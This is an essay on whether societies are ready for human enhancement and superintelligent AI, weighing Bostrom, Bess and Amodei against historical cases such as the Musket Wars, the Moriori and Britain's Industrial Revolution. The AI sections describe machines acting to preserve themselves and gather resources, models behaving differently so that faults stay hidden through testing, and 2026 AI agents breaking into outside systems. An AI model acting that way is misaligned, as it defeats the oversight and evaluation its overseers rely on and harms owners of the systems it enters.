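# Is humanity ready for human enhancement and superintelligent machines? What past leaps in power suggest

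## Two coming leaps in power and what being ready for them means

Human enhancement is the use of biology, drugs or devices to raise a healthy person's abilities rather than treat disease. Superintelligence means a machine, or a system of machines, that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental work. Either would be a large gain in power, and a fair number of the people who study or build the underlying technology expect one or both within decades, or superintelligent machines within a few years. People have long asked whether societies could absorb such gains without a catastrophe. *Danger Ahead With AI* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that machines might come to think better than people do. Even if people kept them subservient by switching off the power now and then, Turing wrote, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled." In 1965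 the statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine."

### Where the two technologies stand

The historian Michael Bess (2016), in *Welcome to the Future*, sorts enhancement into drugs, bioelectronics and genetics. Healthy students and office workers already take pills developed for narcolepsy or attention disorders, for what seem to be small gains in concentration. Brain implants let some paralysed volunteers control a computer by thought, but nobody has shown one that improves a healthy mind. Parents who use IVF can pay for embryo selection, which means choosing among the embryos they already have. Some companies rank the embryos by polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many DNA variants to predict a trait such as height or test performance. Genome editing changes the DNA itself. Doctors use it on patients' own blood cells to treat sickle cell disease, and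 in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first children with heritable edits, which are changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on.

None of this comes close to redesigning a person. People expect bigger changes mostly because of results in animals. In 1999 the neuroscientist Joe Tsien raised the activity of a single gene in mice, and Bess reports that they did five times better than ordinary mice on tests of learning and memory. By 2011 Theodore Berger's team had a chip that could switch a rat's ability to form long-term memories on and off. Many results in mice have not carried over to people, and Bess saw no reason to expect that Tsien's would soon. He thought major genetic interventions were perhaps twenty or more years away.

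The standard reference on superintelligent machines is *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom counted genetic enhancement and brain–machine interfaces among the possible routes to superintelligence, so the subject overlaps with human enhancement. But he judged AI the most plausible route because people can copy a program, edit it and give it more memory, none of which they can do to a brain (Brundage, 2015, *Taking superintelligence seriously*). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But coding is only one kind of mental work, and no developer has shown a system that far exceeds the best people at nearly all kinds.

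### Children with a bomb

The three writers below all worry that power is growing faster than the maturity to use it. Bostrom gave this worry its best-known image when he wrote that, before the prospect of an intelligence explosion, "we humans are like small children playing with ..." (quoted in Khatchadourian (2015), *The Doomsday Invention*). An intelligence explosion is a speculative event in which an AI becomes able to improve itself and soon far surpasses human minds. In the longer passage, which Chace reproduces in *Book review*, a sensible child would put the bomb down gently, back out of the room and find an adult. Bostrom thought there was an almost negligible chance that everyone would have the sense to do this, and he saw no adult to call. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 29* point out a detail that people who repeat the image tend to leave out. There are many children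 and each holds a trigger, so safety depends on the maturity of the least careful one.

Bostrom models the growth of a machine's intelligence as the effort going into improving it, which he calls optimization power, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it further. The effort grows slowly while human engineers supply it. Once the machine does a large share of the work, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next, and if recalcitrance stays constant, growth becomes exponential. Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not be kind, and that almost any final goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Together, these claims imply that the first machine to pull ahead could impose whatever goals its makers gave it, including badly specified ones. This is why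 Bostrom said "We may only ever get one shot at this," a remark recorded by the Oxford Martin School.

Brundage collects some good objections. The economist Robin Hanson argues that intelligence is just a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to outpace the whole world. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding speeds up a technology much, which casts doubt on the top half of the fraction. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that the bottom half might rise steeply as machines reach a limit set by complexity, which human minds may face too. All three objections are about speed. If they are right, humanity has more time to become ready, which matters a lot, but it still has to become ready.

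Bostrom has since written about the harm of delaying superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because people keep dying of age and disease during the delay. The paper counts only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom wrote in the comments on the paper on the forum LessWrong that he would not argue this was the correct stance, so the paper should not be read as a retraction of his earlier views.

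### Bess and the argument from gradual change

Bess reasons from the past, while Bostrom reasons about a machine that nobody has built. In *Artificial Intelligence, Bioenhancement, and the Singularity* (2016), Bess argues that the great technological changes of the past, such as the moves from stone to metal tools, from wandering to farming, and from muscle to mechanical power, came in small steps "spread out over centuries or longer". People therefore had time to develop new values and habits. He says the present change, in which he includes both enhancement and AI, will arrive within four or five decades, or a century at most. In *A Historian's Take on the Future* (2015), he called contemporary society "dangerously unprepared" for it.

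Bess thinks the pace is new because rich countries have built and staffed institutions whose whole purpose is to produce innovation. By his figures, science, engineering and technology employed 0.03% of American workers in 1850, 1.1% in 1950 and 4.2% in 2001. He gives competitive sport as a small example of unreadiness. Performance drugs arrived before sport had rules that could control them, and *Welcome to the Future* describes the result as an arms race between regulators and chemists with no end in sight, along with much disgrace and demoralisation. Bess fears the same for work and school. Competition would raise the standard of normal performance, so people would have to upgrade just to keep up, and those who refused or could not pay would fall behind.

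The comparison with the past is weakest for mechanical power. Britain's industrialisation took about a century, which is the longest Bess allows for the change now under way. So either industrialisation was also uncomfortably fast, or a century is long enough to adapt. Farming is also a poor comparison, because it spread so slowly that hardly anyone had to change how they lived partway through their life. And a technology that took centuries to develop in one country can reach another by ship, fully developed, within a few years, so the average pace of change across the world is not the pace that any particular people experienced.

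### Amodei and technological adolescence

The most recent version comes from Dario Amodei, who is building one of the two technologies. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* takes its central image from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says that if she could ask an alien civilisation only one question, she would ask how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. The essay came out on 26 January 2026 and runs to about 20,000 words, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it is deeply unclear whether its social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield it."

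He describes what is coming more precisely than Bostrom or Bess. By "powerful AI" he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and which its owners can run as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million such geniuses appearing around 2027, and to assess it as a national security adviser would. The country might have hostile aims of its own, or it might follow orders from terrorists or a would-be dictator. Even if it only traded peacefully, it might put everyone out of work. His last concern is indirect effects, which include human enhancement. If AI compresses a century of scientific progress into a decade, he thinks there is "a chance" that people gain the ability to raise human intelligence or radically modify human biology. He worries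 that efforts to make people smarter might also make them more unstable or power-hungry.

Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act, but his support for this is thin. He cites the researchers working on the problem and a few early laws, then falls back on the observation that humanity, in dark circumstances, tends to find the strength it needs at the last minute. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, fairly compares this to the record of Inspector Clouseau. We can check against history whether people do pull through at the last minute.

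Believing that humanity is immature also doesn't settle what to do about it. In a January essay, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read the essay as a case for accelerating, a position he finds abhorrent. By September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow down to let risk prevention catch up. Bess had asked in 2016 for radical self-modification and human-level AI to wait.

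### The case that people adapt

A simple reply to all this is that people adapted to gunpowder, electricity, cars and antibiotics, even though somebody said at most of these steps that society was not ready. More people are alive now than ever before, and they live longer.

IVF is a good example because it is closely related to embryo selection. In 1971 the physician and ethicist Leon Kass argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that making babies this way would be an unethical experiment on the unborn, since nobody could rule out serious damage to the child beforehand. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born healthy in 1978. More than ten million IVF children have followed, most of them healthy too, and people now complain mainly about the price. If governments had waited until every doubt was gone, those people would not exist. Doctors didn't solve the problem of IVF in advance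 but learned by doing it.

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) gives a philosophical version of the reply. He grants that AI raises problems nobody can yet solve, but he separates unsolved problems that people can rationally expect to solve from those that they cannot. Engineers often start projects with problems of the first kind still open, and would build very little otherwise. The distinction seems right, and the dispute is better focused on how to tell beforehand which kind of problem one has. A natural test is whether there will be chances to try, fail and try again. IVF passes easily, because a failure would have been terrible for one family and the doctors would have stopped.

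Past reassurances about AI can also be checked against what happened. Around 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, said that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In an interview excerpted in *Superintelligence 29*, he put the danger perhaps hundreds of years away. He argued that human-level AI needed quite different ideas, because translation programs had read nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and were still far worse translators than people. Translation programs have since improved too much for this evidence to hold. Their improvement does not settle his separate claim that he saw no path by which such software turns evil, which is still disputed.

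The claim that societies have always adapted also suffers from survivorship bias, because only the societies that adapted are still around to make it. Peoples that a new weapon scattered or killed are underrepresented in the history of technology, and a technology that killed everyone would leave no one to write that history. Survivors would therefore see an unbroken record of survival whether the risks had been small or large.

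### What it would mean to be ready

Readiness is a society's ability to absorb a new power without catastrophic harm, given its institutions, knowledge and habits at the time. It depends on the power in question, so a country can be ready for cars but not for nuclear weapons. Readiness matters most in an abrupt power increase, which is a gain in what people can do that comes faster than the laws, norms and skills governing its use can change.

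Readiness consists of two abilities. Coping capacity is the short-term ability to respond to a shock, take the damage and recover. Adaptive capacity is the longer-term ability to change rules and practices based on what people have learned. For example, a government uses boats and hospital beds to cope with a river flood, and adapts by banning new houses on the flood plain. It can be excellent at rescuing people without ever passing such a ban.

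Adaptive capacity helps a society only if it survives its failures. A failure is recoverable if the society can repair the damage and do better next time. Adler contrasts recoverable and unrecoverable failures in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A space agency that crashes a lander loses a few years and some hundreds of millions of dollars, but it can try again. The book argues that a failure to control superintelligence could kill every person on Earth. The two kinds of failure call for different standards of care, whether or not one accepts the book's argument.

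A technology is untested and high-stakes if its first full-scale use is also its first real test and its failure could be very large. Small trials help only to the extent that the technology behaves the same way at full scale. Amodei doubts that AI does. AI models are known to behave differently in different circumstances, so a fault could arise in training and stay hidden through testing and small-scale use.

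We can apply these ideas to nine cases by asking the same questions about each. Five are in the past: muskets in New Zealand, the Industrial Revolution in Britain, the Trinity and Castle Bravo bomb tests, the nuclear standoff since 1945, and the pause on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. Four are still unfolding: editing human embryos, selecting embryos for intelligence, the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, and the spread of AI through work and research.

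1. How fast did the power come, compared with the response? Ten years is slow for a technology if the law changes in two, and fast if the law takes forty.
2. Who suffered, and how badly? A nation can come out richer while a generation of its workers, or a neighbouring people, pays for it. "Society adapted" often hides this.
3. Did anyone foresee the danger? If so, it matters whether they had the standing to act, and whether they had the right danger in mind.
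4. Was the first large failure recoverable, and for whom?

The cases were chosen to differ in period, scale, who held the power and how things turned out. They are not a random sample of technologies, so the share that ended well does not give the probability that the next one will. But one clear case of a people failing to adapt in time is enough to disprove the claim that societies always do, and one case of a people safely taking in a dangerous power is enough to disprove the claim that they never can. Where a case did end well, the details of who acted, how early and with what authority show what the good outcome depended on.

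## Muskets in New Zealand, about 1807 to 1845

Europeans had spent about three centuries developing muskets before ships brought them to New Zealand. Māori had fought hand to hand with weapons of wood and stone. They lived in independent tribes, so no government could have limited who bought guns. Between about 1818 and 1840, tribes with muskets attacked tribes with few or none across nearly the whole country. Historians usually call these conflicts the Musket Wars, although Angela Ballara, a leading authority on them, thinks the name overstates the musket's role.

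### How one tribe got ahead

Whaling crews and flax traders sold Māori their first guns, mainly in the Bay of Islands in the far north. Many of the guns were old and unreliable. In 1807 or 1808 the northern tribe Ngāpuhi took a few guns to Moremonui to fight Ngāti Whātua, who had none. Ngāti Whātua ambushed Ngāpuhi, took advantage of the time they needed to reload, and won. Two brothers of the future war leader Hongi Hika died, and Hongi survived by hiding in a swamp, according to Ballara's biography *Hongi Hika* (1990).

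After later campaigns, Hongi decided that muskets would be useful if he had enough of them, but they were very expensive. In 1820 one musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, according to Basil Keane's *Musket wars* in the online encyclopaedia Te Ara. Hongi paid partly with the labour of captives. NZHistory's *Hongi Hika* records that his raiders destroyed some 50 villages in 1818 and brought home about 2,000 prisoners, whom he made prepare flax to trade for guns. He also protected the missionaries who arrived in 1814, because their presence attracted the ships that sold guns. The missionaries refused to sell muskets or even mend them. They are the closest example here of people who saw the danger and tried to act on it, but they had no authority over the traders.

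In 1820 Hongi sailed to England, where he helped a Cambridge professor compile a Māori dictionary and met George IV. He was given a suit of armour and many other presents, most of which he traded in Sydney for about 300 muskets. Te Hīnaki, a chief from what is now Auckland, was in Sydney too. He had once delivered 50 ships' spars for a single musket, according to the Dictionary of NZ Biography's *Te Hinaki*. Hongi spoke openly of his plan to attack Te Hīnaki's people, and the two men then sailed home together. An old encyclopaedia entry on Te Ara (2009) dates their arrival to 11 July 1821 and the start of Hongi's siege of Te Hīnaki's fort to 5 September. Te Hīnaki therefore had about eight weeks at home to prepare, and at 50 spars each he could not have bought enough muskets to catch up. Hongi took the fort, and Te Hīnaki died there.

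Over the next two years Hongi led large expeditions against tribes as far south as Rotorua and won repeatedly. Firepower explains some of his success, but Ballara stresses that the muskets often failed and that tribes who had only heard of them lived in great fear. At Mātakitaki in 1822, about 3,000 Ngāpuhi attacked a fortified settlement where perhaps 5,000 people (the lower of the estimates in NZHistory) had taken refuge. Many of the defenders died in the rush to escape the shooting. Part of Hongi's advantage therefore came from the novelty of muskets, which would wear off as people learned what the weapons could and could not do.

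### How many died

Keane thinks the wars probably killed about 20,000 people, directly or indirectly. In a population near 100,000, that is about one person in five over roughly a generation. NZHistory notes that more people may have died in these wars than the 18,000 New Zealanders who died in the First World War, when the country's population was more than ten times as large.

Neither the 20,000 nor the 100,000 is reliable. Nobody kept a count, and the figures for single battles vary widely. Some accounts say 1,000 Ngāti Whātua died when Hongi finally defeated them in 1825, while Hongi said 100. The Māori studies scholar Rawiri Taonui gives more examples in his New Zealand Books review of Ballara's book *Taua*. Ballara found that writers had inflated 300 to 500 deaths at Kaiapoi to more than 1,400, and 60 deaths at Te Tōtara to 1,000. Missionaries had a motive to exaggerate, since horror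 at home brought support for the mission. Simon Chapple complains in the NZ Herald that estimates of war deaths lack any coherent method and range from 300 to 2,000 a year.

The population figure comes from a guess by a naturalist on James Cook's second voyage, who had mostly seen the thinly settled South Island. European visitors' guesses in the 1820s ranged from 130,000 to more than 500,000. Demographers still favour about 100,000, because it fits plausible rates of growth since the first settlers arrived. If the true number was higher, the wars killed a smaller share of the population.

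Population estimates at least rule out the most extreme claims about war deaths. Ian Pool and Tahu Kukutai's *Taupori Māori*, in Te Ara, puts Māori deaths from all causes between 1810 and 1840 at about 120,000, with perhaps 700 a year from war, or about one death in six. Early writers claimed that fighting killed 60,000 to 80,000 people between 1820 and 1840, which would be most or all of the deaths in those years. A war toll near 20,000 for 1810 to 1840 is believable, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Disease killed far more Māori, then and in the decades that followed.

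### The displaced, and the invasion of the Chatham Islands

Many of the people who suffered most did not die in battle. Victors carried off captives as slaves, and whole tribes fled. Ballara writes in the biography that Hongi's campaigns began a series of wars and migrations that uprooted people across almost the whole North Island. In *Taua* she cautions that people commonly left home in dangerous times and came back later, so the empty land that Europeans described did not prove that its owners were dead. But some tribes never got their land back. The colonial Native Land Court later based ownership on who held the land in 1840, which made many conquests permanent.

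The worst case followed a long series of displacements. The Waikato tribes, whom Hongi had beaten in 1822, armed themselves and invaded Taranaki, on the west coast, in 1826. Several Taranaki tribes moved south to Cook Strait, where they quarrelled with their allies over conquered land. Two of them, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, looked for somewhere else to live. A man who had visited the Chatham Islands, almost 800 kilometres out to sea, told them that the islands were full of food and that the inhabitants "do not understand how to fight, and they have no weapons" (Te Ara, *Chatham Islands*). In November 1835 the two tribes seized a trading ship in Wellington Harbour and used it to take about 900 people to the islands in two voyages.

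The inhabitants were the Moriori, a Polynesian people who then numbered around 1,700. They lived by Nunuku's Law, a ban on killing that went back many generations. The first shipload of newcomers arrived sick from overcrowding and lack of water, and Moriori nursed them back to health. When the newcomers began walking the land to claim it, about 1,000 Moriori men met in council. The younger men wanted to fight, pointing out that Moriori outnumbered the newcomers two to one. The council sided with the elders, who answered, according to Denise Davis and the Moriori leader Māui Solomon, that the law was a covenant with their gods and they could not break it.

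The invaders killed about 300 people, or one in six, and enslaved the rest. The death figure comes from Māori accounts cited in New Zealand's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021*. More Moriori died in captivity than in the first attacks. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863 from all causes, including European diseases and what they called *kongenge*, or despair. According to Tony Verdon, the Waitangi Tribunal found that the captors forbade Moriori to marry or have children. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left. Britain had annexed the islands in 1842, knowing about the slavery, but officials did nothing to relieve it before the late 1850s. In 1870 the Native Land Court gave more than 97% of the land to the conquerors.

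After a British crew shot a Moriori man in a misunderstanding over fishing nets in 1791, the elders decided that their own side was partly to blame and devised a ritual for greeting future visitors. This was a reasonable lesson to draw from one death, but it did not help against people who had come to take the islands. Nunuku's Law had worked for centuries among people who all accepted it, but it could not bind outsiders. The elders were not responsible for what the invaders did, and nobody knows whether fighting would have saved more lives. But their experience shows that a society can have strong institutions and learn from past events, and still be unready for a new kind of danger.

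The conquerors' descendants see the history differently. In its 2021 submission on the Taia Historic Reserve, Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri based its claim to exclusive authority over that land on the conquest of 1835–36. The tribe also questioned the accuracy of the historical account in the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill*, but the committee examining the bill kept the account. Moriori survived. In the 2013 census, 738 people identified as Moriori, and a cultural revival has been under way since 1980. But their language had no living speakers by 1900, and most of their descendants now live outside the Chatham Islands. Even with the revival, Moriori are a clear case of a people who could not adapt in time.

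### How the fighting subsided

The fighting on the mainland died down because of several overlapping changes. The first was the spread of muskets. Hongi's neighbours in the Bay of Islands bought guns to defend themselves against him, and tribes further south then did the same. According to Oratia's *The Forgotten Wars Teacher Resource 1* (2023), the Ngāti Toa chief Te Pēhi Kupe also travelled to Britain and brought back a large supply. Keane writes that a tribe with a few poor muskets could do little except frighten people, while a tribe with hundreds had its greatest advantage against a tribe with none. Once a tribe had all the guns it needed, it stopped buying in bulk and its people could return to ordinary work. In 1832 Waikato drove back a Ngāpuhi invasion, and in the South Island Ngāi Tahu became much harder to beat once they had muskets.

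Māori also redesigned their forts, known as pā, with a light outer fence to slow attackers at close range and a stronger inner fence. Defenders fired through the inner fence from a trench behind it. Later builders angled the defences so that defenders could shoot attackers from the side, and used bundles of green flax to deaden incoming shot. Attacks now required more men and powder, and gained less.

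By the 1830s the tribes were also tired. Long campaigns kept people from growing food, and European diseases were killing them. NZHistory describes economic rivalry replacing warfare, in which tribes could compete by selling to Europeans. Māori had always had ways to avoid a fight, such as gifts and arranged marriages, and Christianity may have added another. A chief had to avenge relatives who had died in battle, and the new religion could give him an honourable reason to stop. In 1845 the Anglican bishop and a British major talked a war party out of an attack, and its members fired their last shots into the air.

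Taonui asks whether peace came from Christianity, the balance of arms or both. The timing makes it hard to tell. Missionaries lived in the Bay of Islands throughout Hongi's campaigns without stopping them, and Māori converted in large numbers only in the 1830s, when the tribes were already becoming equally armed. Equal arms cannot have been enough by themselves, since Waikato and Taranaki forces kept fighting through the first half of the 1830s.

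The danger was greatest while some tribes had many muskets and their neighbours had hardly any, so it did not simply rise with the number of guns. Ballara puts the high point of the spiral of war and trade in the early 1820s, while other accounts put the peak of violence in 1832 and 1833. These dates conflict less than they seem to, because the imbalance moved south with the guns and each region had its own dangerous years.

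The value of restricting a technology therefore depends heavily on timing. If every trader had refused to sell muskets before 1818, Hongi could not have armed his expeditions, but if they had started refusing in late 1821, he would have kept most of the guns in the north. The Māori case doesn't show that spreading a weapon to everyone is generally safe, because Māori could build forts that stopped musket balls, while nuclear deterrence has to work without any comparable defence.

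### Muskets, custom and potatoes

The traditional explanation is that muskets caused the wars. In this account, tribes that got guns could suddenly win with few losses, and their victims had to get guns or perish, so each tribe that armed itself drove others to do the same. If this is right, an abrupt increase in power can destabilise a society more or less on its own, and the obvious remedy is to control the supply.

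Ballara's *Taua* argues that Māori fought for reasons set by their own customs, above all the duty to answer an offence, and would have fought most of these wars without muskets. She accepts that muskets made fighting more destructive, but less so than earlier writers assumed. Māori made long-distance expeditions before they had muskets, and at least two tribes made them with relatively few guns. Custom could also restrain the use of guns. In 1819 two branches of Ngāpuhi that had access to muskets fought each other with traditional weapons, because they were close kin and wanted to avoid many deaths. Hongi used the new weapons for what Ballara says were traditional aims, and he did not try to occupy the land of the people he defeated.

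Ballara and the historian James Belich also point to the potato. Only men could grow kūmara, the sweet potato that Māori had relied on, because of the rituals involved, so warriors had to stay home for part of the year. Women and slaves could grow ordinary potatoes, which also gave more food per hectare. Potatoes fed war parties on long journeys and paid for muskets, and the captives that war parties brought back grew more potatoes.

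On Ballara's view, a new power makes existing quarrels deadlier, so the same invention could do much less harm in a society with fewer quarrels or stronger restraints. Anyone judging readiness would then have to study a society's conflicts and customs as closely as the technology. Her view is a useful correction, but it probably gives the musket too little weight. Taonui objects that it underrates a weapon only one side has, and that Māori would hardly have traded so much for guns that gave them no great advantage. The history of Hongi's feud supports him. Ngāpuhi had wanted revenge on Ngāti Whātua for some 17 years, since the defeat at Moremonui, but they won their decisive victory only in 1825, after Hongi had armed them. The grievance alone cannot explain why the victory came when it did.

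The potato was also new, as Europeans had brought it to New Zealand only in the late eighteenth century, so its role doesn't show that new powers are harmless. Someone looking for the dangerous import in 1800 would have needed to consider the potato, and what people might do once they had both potatoes and guns.

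## The Industrial Revolution in Britain, 1780 to 1900

Many Māori tribes had only a few years to respond to the musket, which reached them ready-made, but Britain had far longer to adapt to the steam engine. James Watt patented his version in 1769, and *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) estimates that steam added just 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Steam's largest contribution came between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after the patent. Bess argues that slow change gives people time to adapt, and Britain did eventually come through well. But wages probably lagged behind output for decades, child mortality was shockingly high in the growing cities, and Parliament was usually slow to act on harms that doctors and its own committees had described.

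### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused English industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen (2009) argues in *Engels' pause* that Engels was largely right about the period he described. On Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, meaning pay adjusted for the prices workers faced, rose by only 12%. Real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. An average wage in 1900 therefore bought about two and a half times as much as in 1780, with nearly all of that gain coming after 1840.

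Allen explains both the pause and its end by a shortage of capital. New machines raised output only if somebody also paid for mills, and for houses and streets in the towns where the mills stood. Extra workers were a poor substitute for this capital. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2 in 1810, so a 10% change in their relative price changed the ratio of capital to labour by only about 2%. Inventions made each worker more productive, which affected the economy much as a sudden influx of workers would have. Capital became scarce, so its owners could earn more from it. The rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the middle of the nineteenth, and profits rose from about 20% of national income to more than 40%.

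The high profits then paid for the missing capital. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen has landlords and capitalists doing all the saving:

investment ÷ national income = 0.196 × profits' share + 0.138 × land rents' share

Allen estimates that profits and rents each took about 22% of national income in 1770. The formula then gives an investment rate of about 7%. By 1850 profits took 42% and rents about 10%, which raises the investment rate to nearly 10%. More investment meant more capital for each worker, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with productivity.

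Allen tested the explanation by changing one thing at a time in his model. With productivity growth held at its pre-industrial rate, the economy did not grow and inequality did not change. With no population growth, wages kept up with output because there were no extra workers to equip and house. But Britain's actual population kept growing just as fast after 1860, when wages rose strongly, so population growth alone cannot have caused the pause in wages.

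Allen concludes that wages rising in line with productivity "was not a viable option", because income had to shift towards the people who saved. If he is right, later growth required much of the workers' loss, and no law could have spared them. But his model has no government that could tax the rich and build houses or sewers with the money, so it explains how Britain financed its industrialisation without showing that this was the only way to do it.

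### How bad was the pause?

Crafts rechecked Allen's two headline figures. Allen's method should have given a 39% rise in output per worker, and the 12% rise in wages comes from an older series by Charles Feinstein. Wages rose by 18% in the series Allen used in his model. With the corrected figures, output per worker grew about twice as fast as wages, compared with nearly four times as fast in the original figures.

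Other historians doubt that there was much of a pause. Crafts reports that real wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840 in Gregory Clark's series, and by 35% in one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. In Clark's series, real wages grew faster than output per worker.

Much of the disagreement between Clark and Feinstein is about prices. Historians have to estimate what a typical family bought and what it cost, and small changes to the basket add up over sixty years. In *Pessimism preserved* (2007), Allen combined what he considered the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's price indices, and the result was much closer to Feinstein's. Historians also have to choose whose pay to count. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), Clark used the wages of building workers. Most older estimates of yearly income start from a day's wage, although nobody knows how many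 days a labourer worked. In *Unreal wages?* (2019), Humphries and Weisdorf avoided this problem by using the pay of workers hired by the year, and found that estimates from day wages had understated incomes during the Industrial Revolution. However, some of the extra income may have come from working more days, in which case the loss of rest offset part of the gain.

Crafts prefers the gloomier wage data to either alternative, but he rejects Allen's claim that workers' share of national income collapsed. Measuring that share requires adjusting wages by the prices of what the country produced, and cotton cloth and other exports were getting cheaper much faster than the things workers bought. By this measure, labour's share rose from about 56% in 1800 to 59% in 1840, whereas Allen had it falling to 49%. Profits still rose as a share of income, but mostly at the expense of landowners. Crafts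 thinks wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. He also points out that the population was growing at more than 1% a year, and that in earlier centuries growth like that between 1770 and 1820 would have cut real wages by about 25%, so even a small rise was a decent result.

So it is uncertain how far the average worker fell behind. Even Clark's figure amounts to only about 0.6% a year, too little for most people to notice from one year to the next. But averages hide the people who lost most, such as handloom weavers, whose trade changed much faster than the national economy. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap and plentiful, which at first benefited the weavers who turned it into cloth. Crafts gives their weekly pay as 75 old pence in 1770 and 276 in 1805. After the power loom arrived, their pay fell back to 75 by 1830. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to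 43,000 in 1850. A man who took up weaving at twenty in 1805 would have lost nearly three-quarters of his pay by the age of 45.

### The cities

By 1851 more than half the people of England and Wales lived in settlements of at least 2,500. *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020) calculates their life expectancy from the official death records that began in 1837. Between 1838 and 1844 life expectancy at birth was 27 years in Liverpool and 28 in Manchester. It averaged 33 across seven large towns, of which Bradford had the highest, at 38. These figures are so low mainly because so many children died, and a person who reached twenty in Manchester could expect to live well past 28.

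In Liverpool, 236 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday, and 301 of every 1,000 children who reached it died before their fifth. Almost half of the city's children therefore died before the age of five, compared with about one in six in a group of mostly rural districts in Devon. Liverpool's infant death rate is probably somewhat too high, because many parents there did not register births, but this does not affect the rate for older children.

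Szreter and Mooney argued in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (1998) that the cities were getting worse, and put life expectancy in the largest towns at only 29 or 30 in the 1830s and 1840s. Szreter blamed local politics, above all ratepayers who would not pay for decent water, drains and housing. Davenport finds the evidence for a sudden crisis weak. The supposed fall in life expectancy from the 1820s rests entirely on burial records from Glasgow, the Liverpool figure on deaths in a single year, and the Manchester figure on the most urban parts of the city. Deaths among young children do seem to have risen in the 1830s, but they also rose in English villages and in Stockholm, which was hardly growing. Davenport suspects that scarlet fever became more virulent. She restated her case in a reply to her critics, *Nineteenth-century mortality trends* (2021).

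Davenport also notes that in London in the mid-eighteenth century, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies died in their first year, a worse rate than in Liverpool or Manchester a century later. City life had improved a great deal before 1820, partly thanks to inoculation and vaccination against smallpox.

In her account, the large towns stayed unhealthy for decades rather than suffering a special catastrophe in the 1830s and 1840s. Their average life expectancy was still 33 years in the 1860s and did not rise until the 1870s. Real wages had been growing for about thirty years by then, but higher pay alone did not make the towns healthier, because a family could use it to buy more bread but not a sewer. The shortage of capital that Allen describes probably contributed too, since he notes that builders put up the new cities cheaply.

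### How long the law took

Doctors described the harm to factory children early. In 1784 Lancashire magistrates asked Thomas Percival, a Manchester physician, to investigate a fever at a cotton mill in Radcliffe. In his report, Percival also criticised the children's long hours and night work. The magistrates resolved to stop sending pauper apprentices to mills that worked them at night or for more than ten hours a day. Sir Robert Peel, whose family firm ran the mill, later took a bill through Parliament that became the act of 1802 and limited apprentices to twelve hours a day. Local volunteers were responsible for enforcing it. The limit did not cover children who lived with their parents, and mill owners increasingly hired them. An act of 1819 covered all children in cotton mills but again provided no paid inspectors.

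The Factory Act of 1833 finally provided inspectors, though only four. It barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week and required them to attend school. At first inspectors struggled to prove a child's age, because the state did not register births until 1837. The act of 1844 limited women's hours and made owners fence off dangerous machinery. The act of 1847 set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers, but some owners evaded it by staggering shifts until Parliament tightened the rules in 1850.

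The history of public health is similar. In 1842 the civil servant Edwin Chadwick published a report on filth and disease in the towns, and government statisticians published life tables for Liverpool in 1843 and Manchester in 1846. The Public Health Act of 1848 let towns set up boards of health, and allowed a national board to impose one where more than 23 people per 1,000 died each year. In urban Manchester the rate had been 35. But most towns could still choose to do little, and Parliament abolished the national board in 1858. Local authorities throughout England and Wales, outside London, did not have a full set of duties over sewers and water until a new act in 1875.

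The table adds unions and schooling. It gives the time from the first serious official or medical evidence of a harm to the first law that dealt with it reasonably well.

| Harm | Evidence | First law | Effective law | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwork of factory children | 1784 | 1802 | 1833 | 49 years |
| Filthy, disease-ridden towns | 1842 | 1848 | 1875 | 33 years |
| Workers unable to bargain together legally | 1824 | 1824 | 1875 | 51 years |
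| Poor children without schooling | 1816 | 1833 | 1880 | 64 years |

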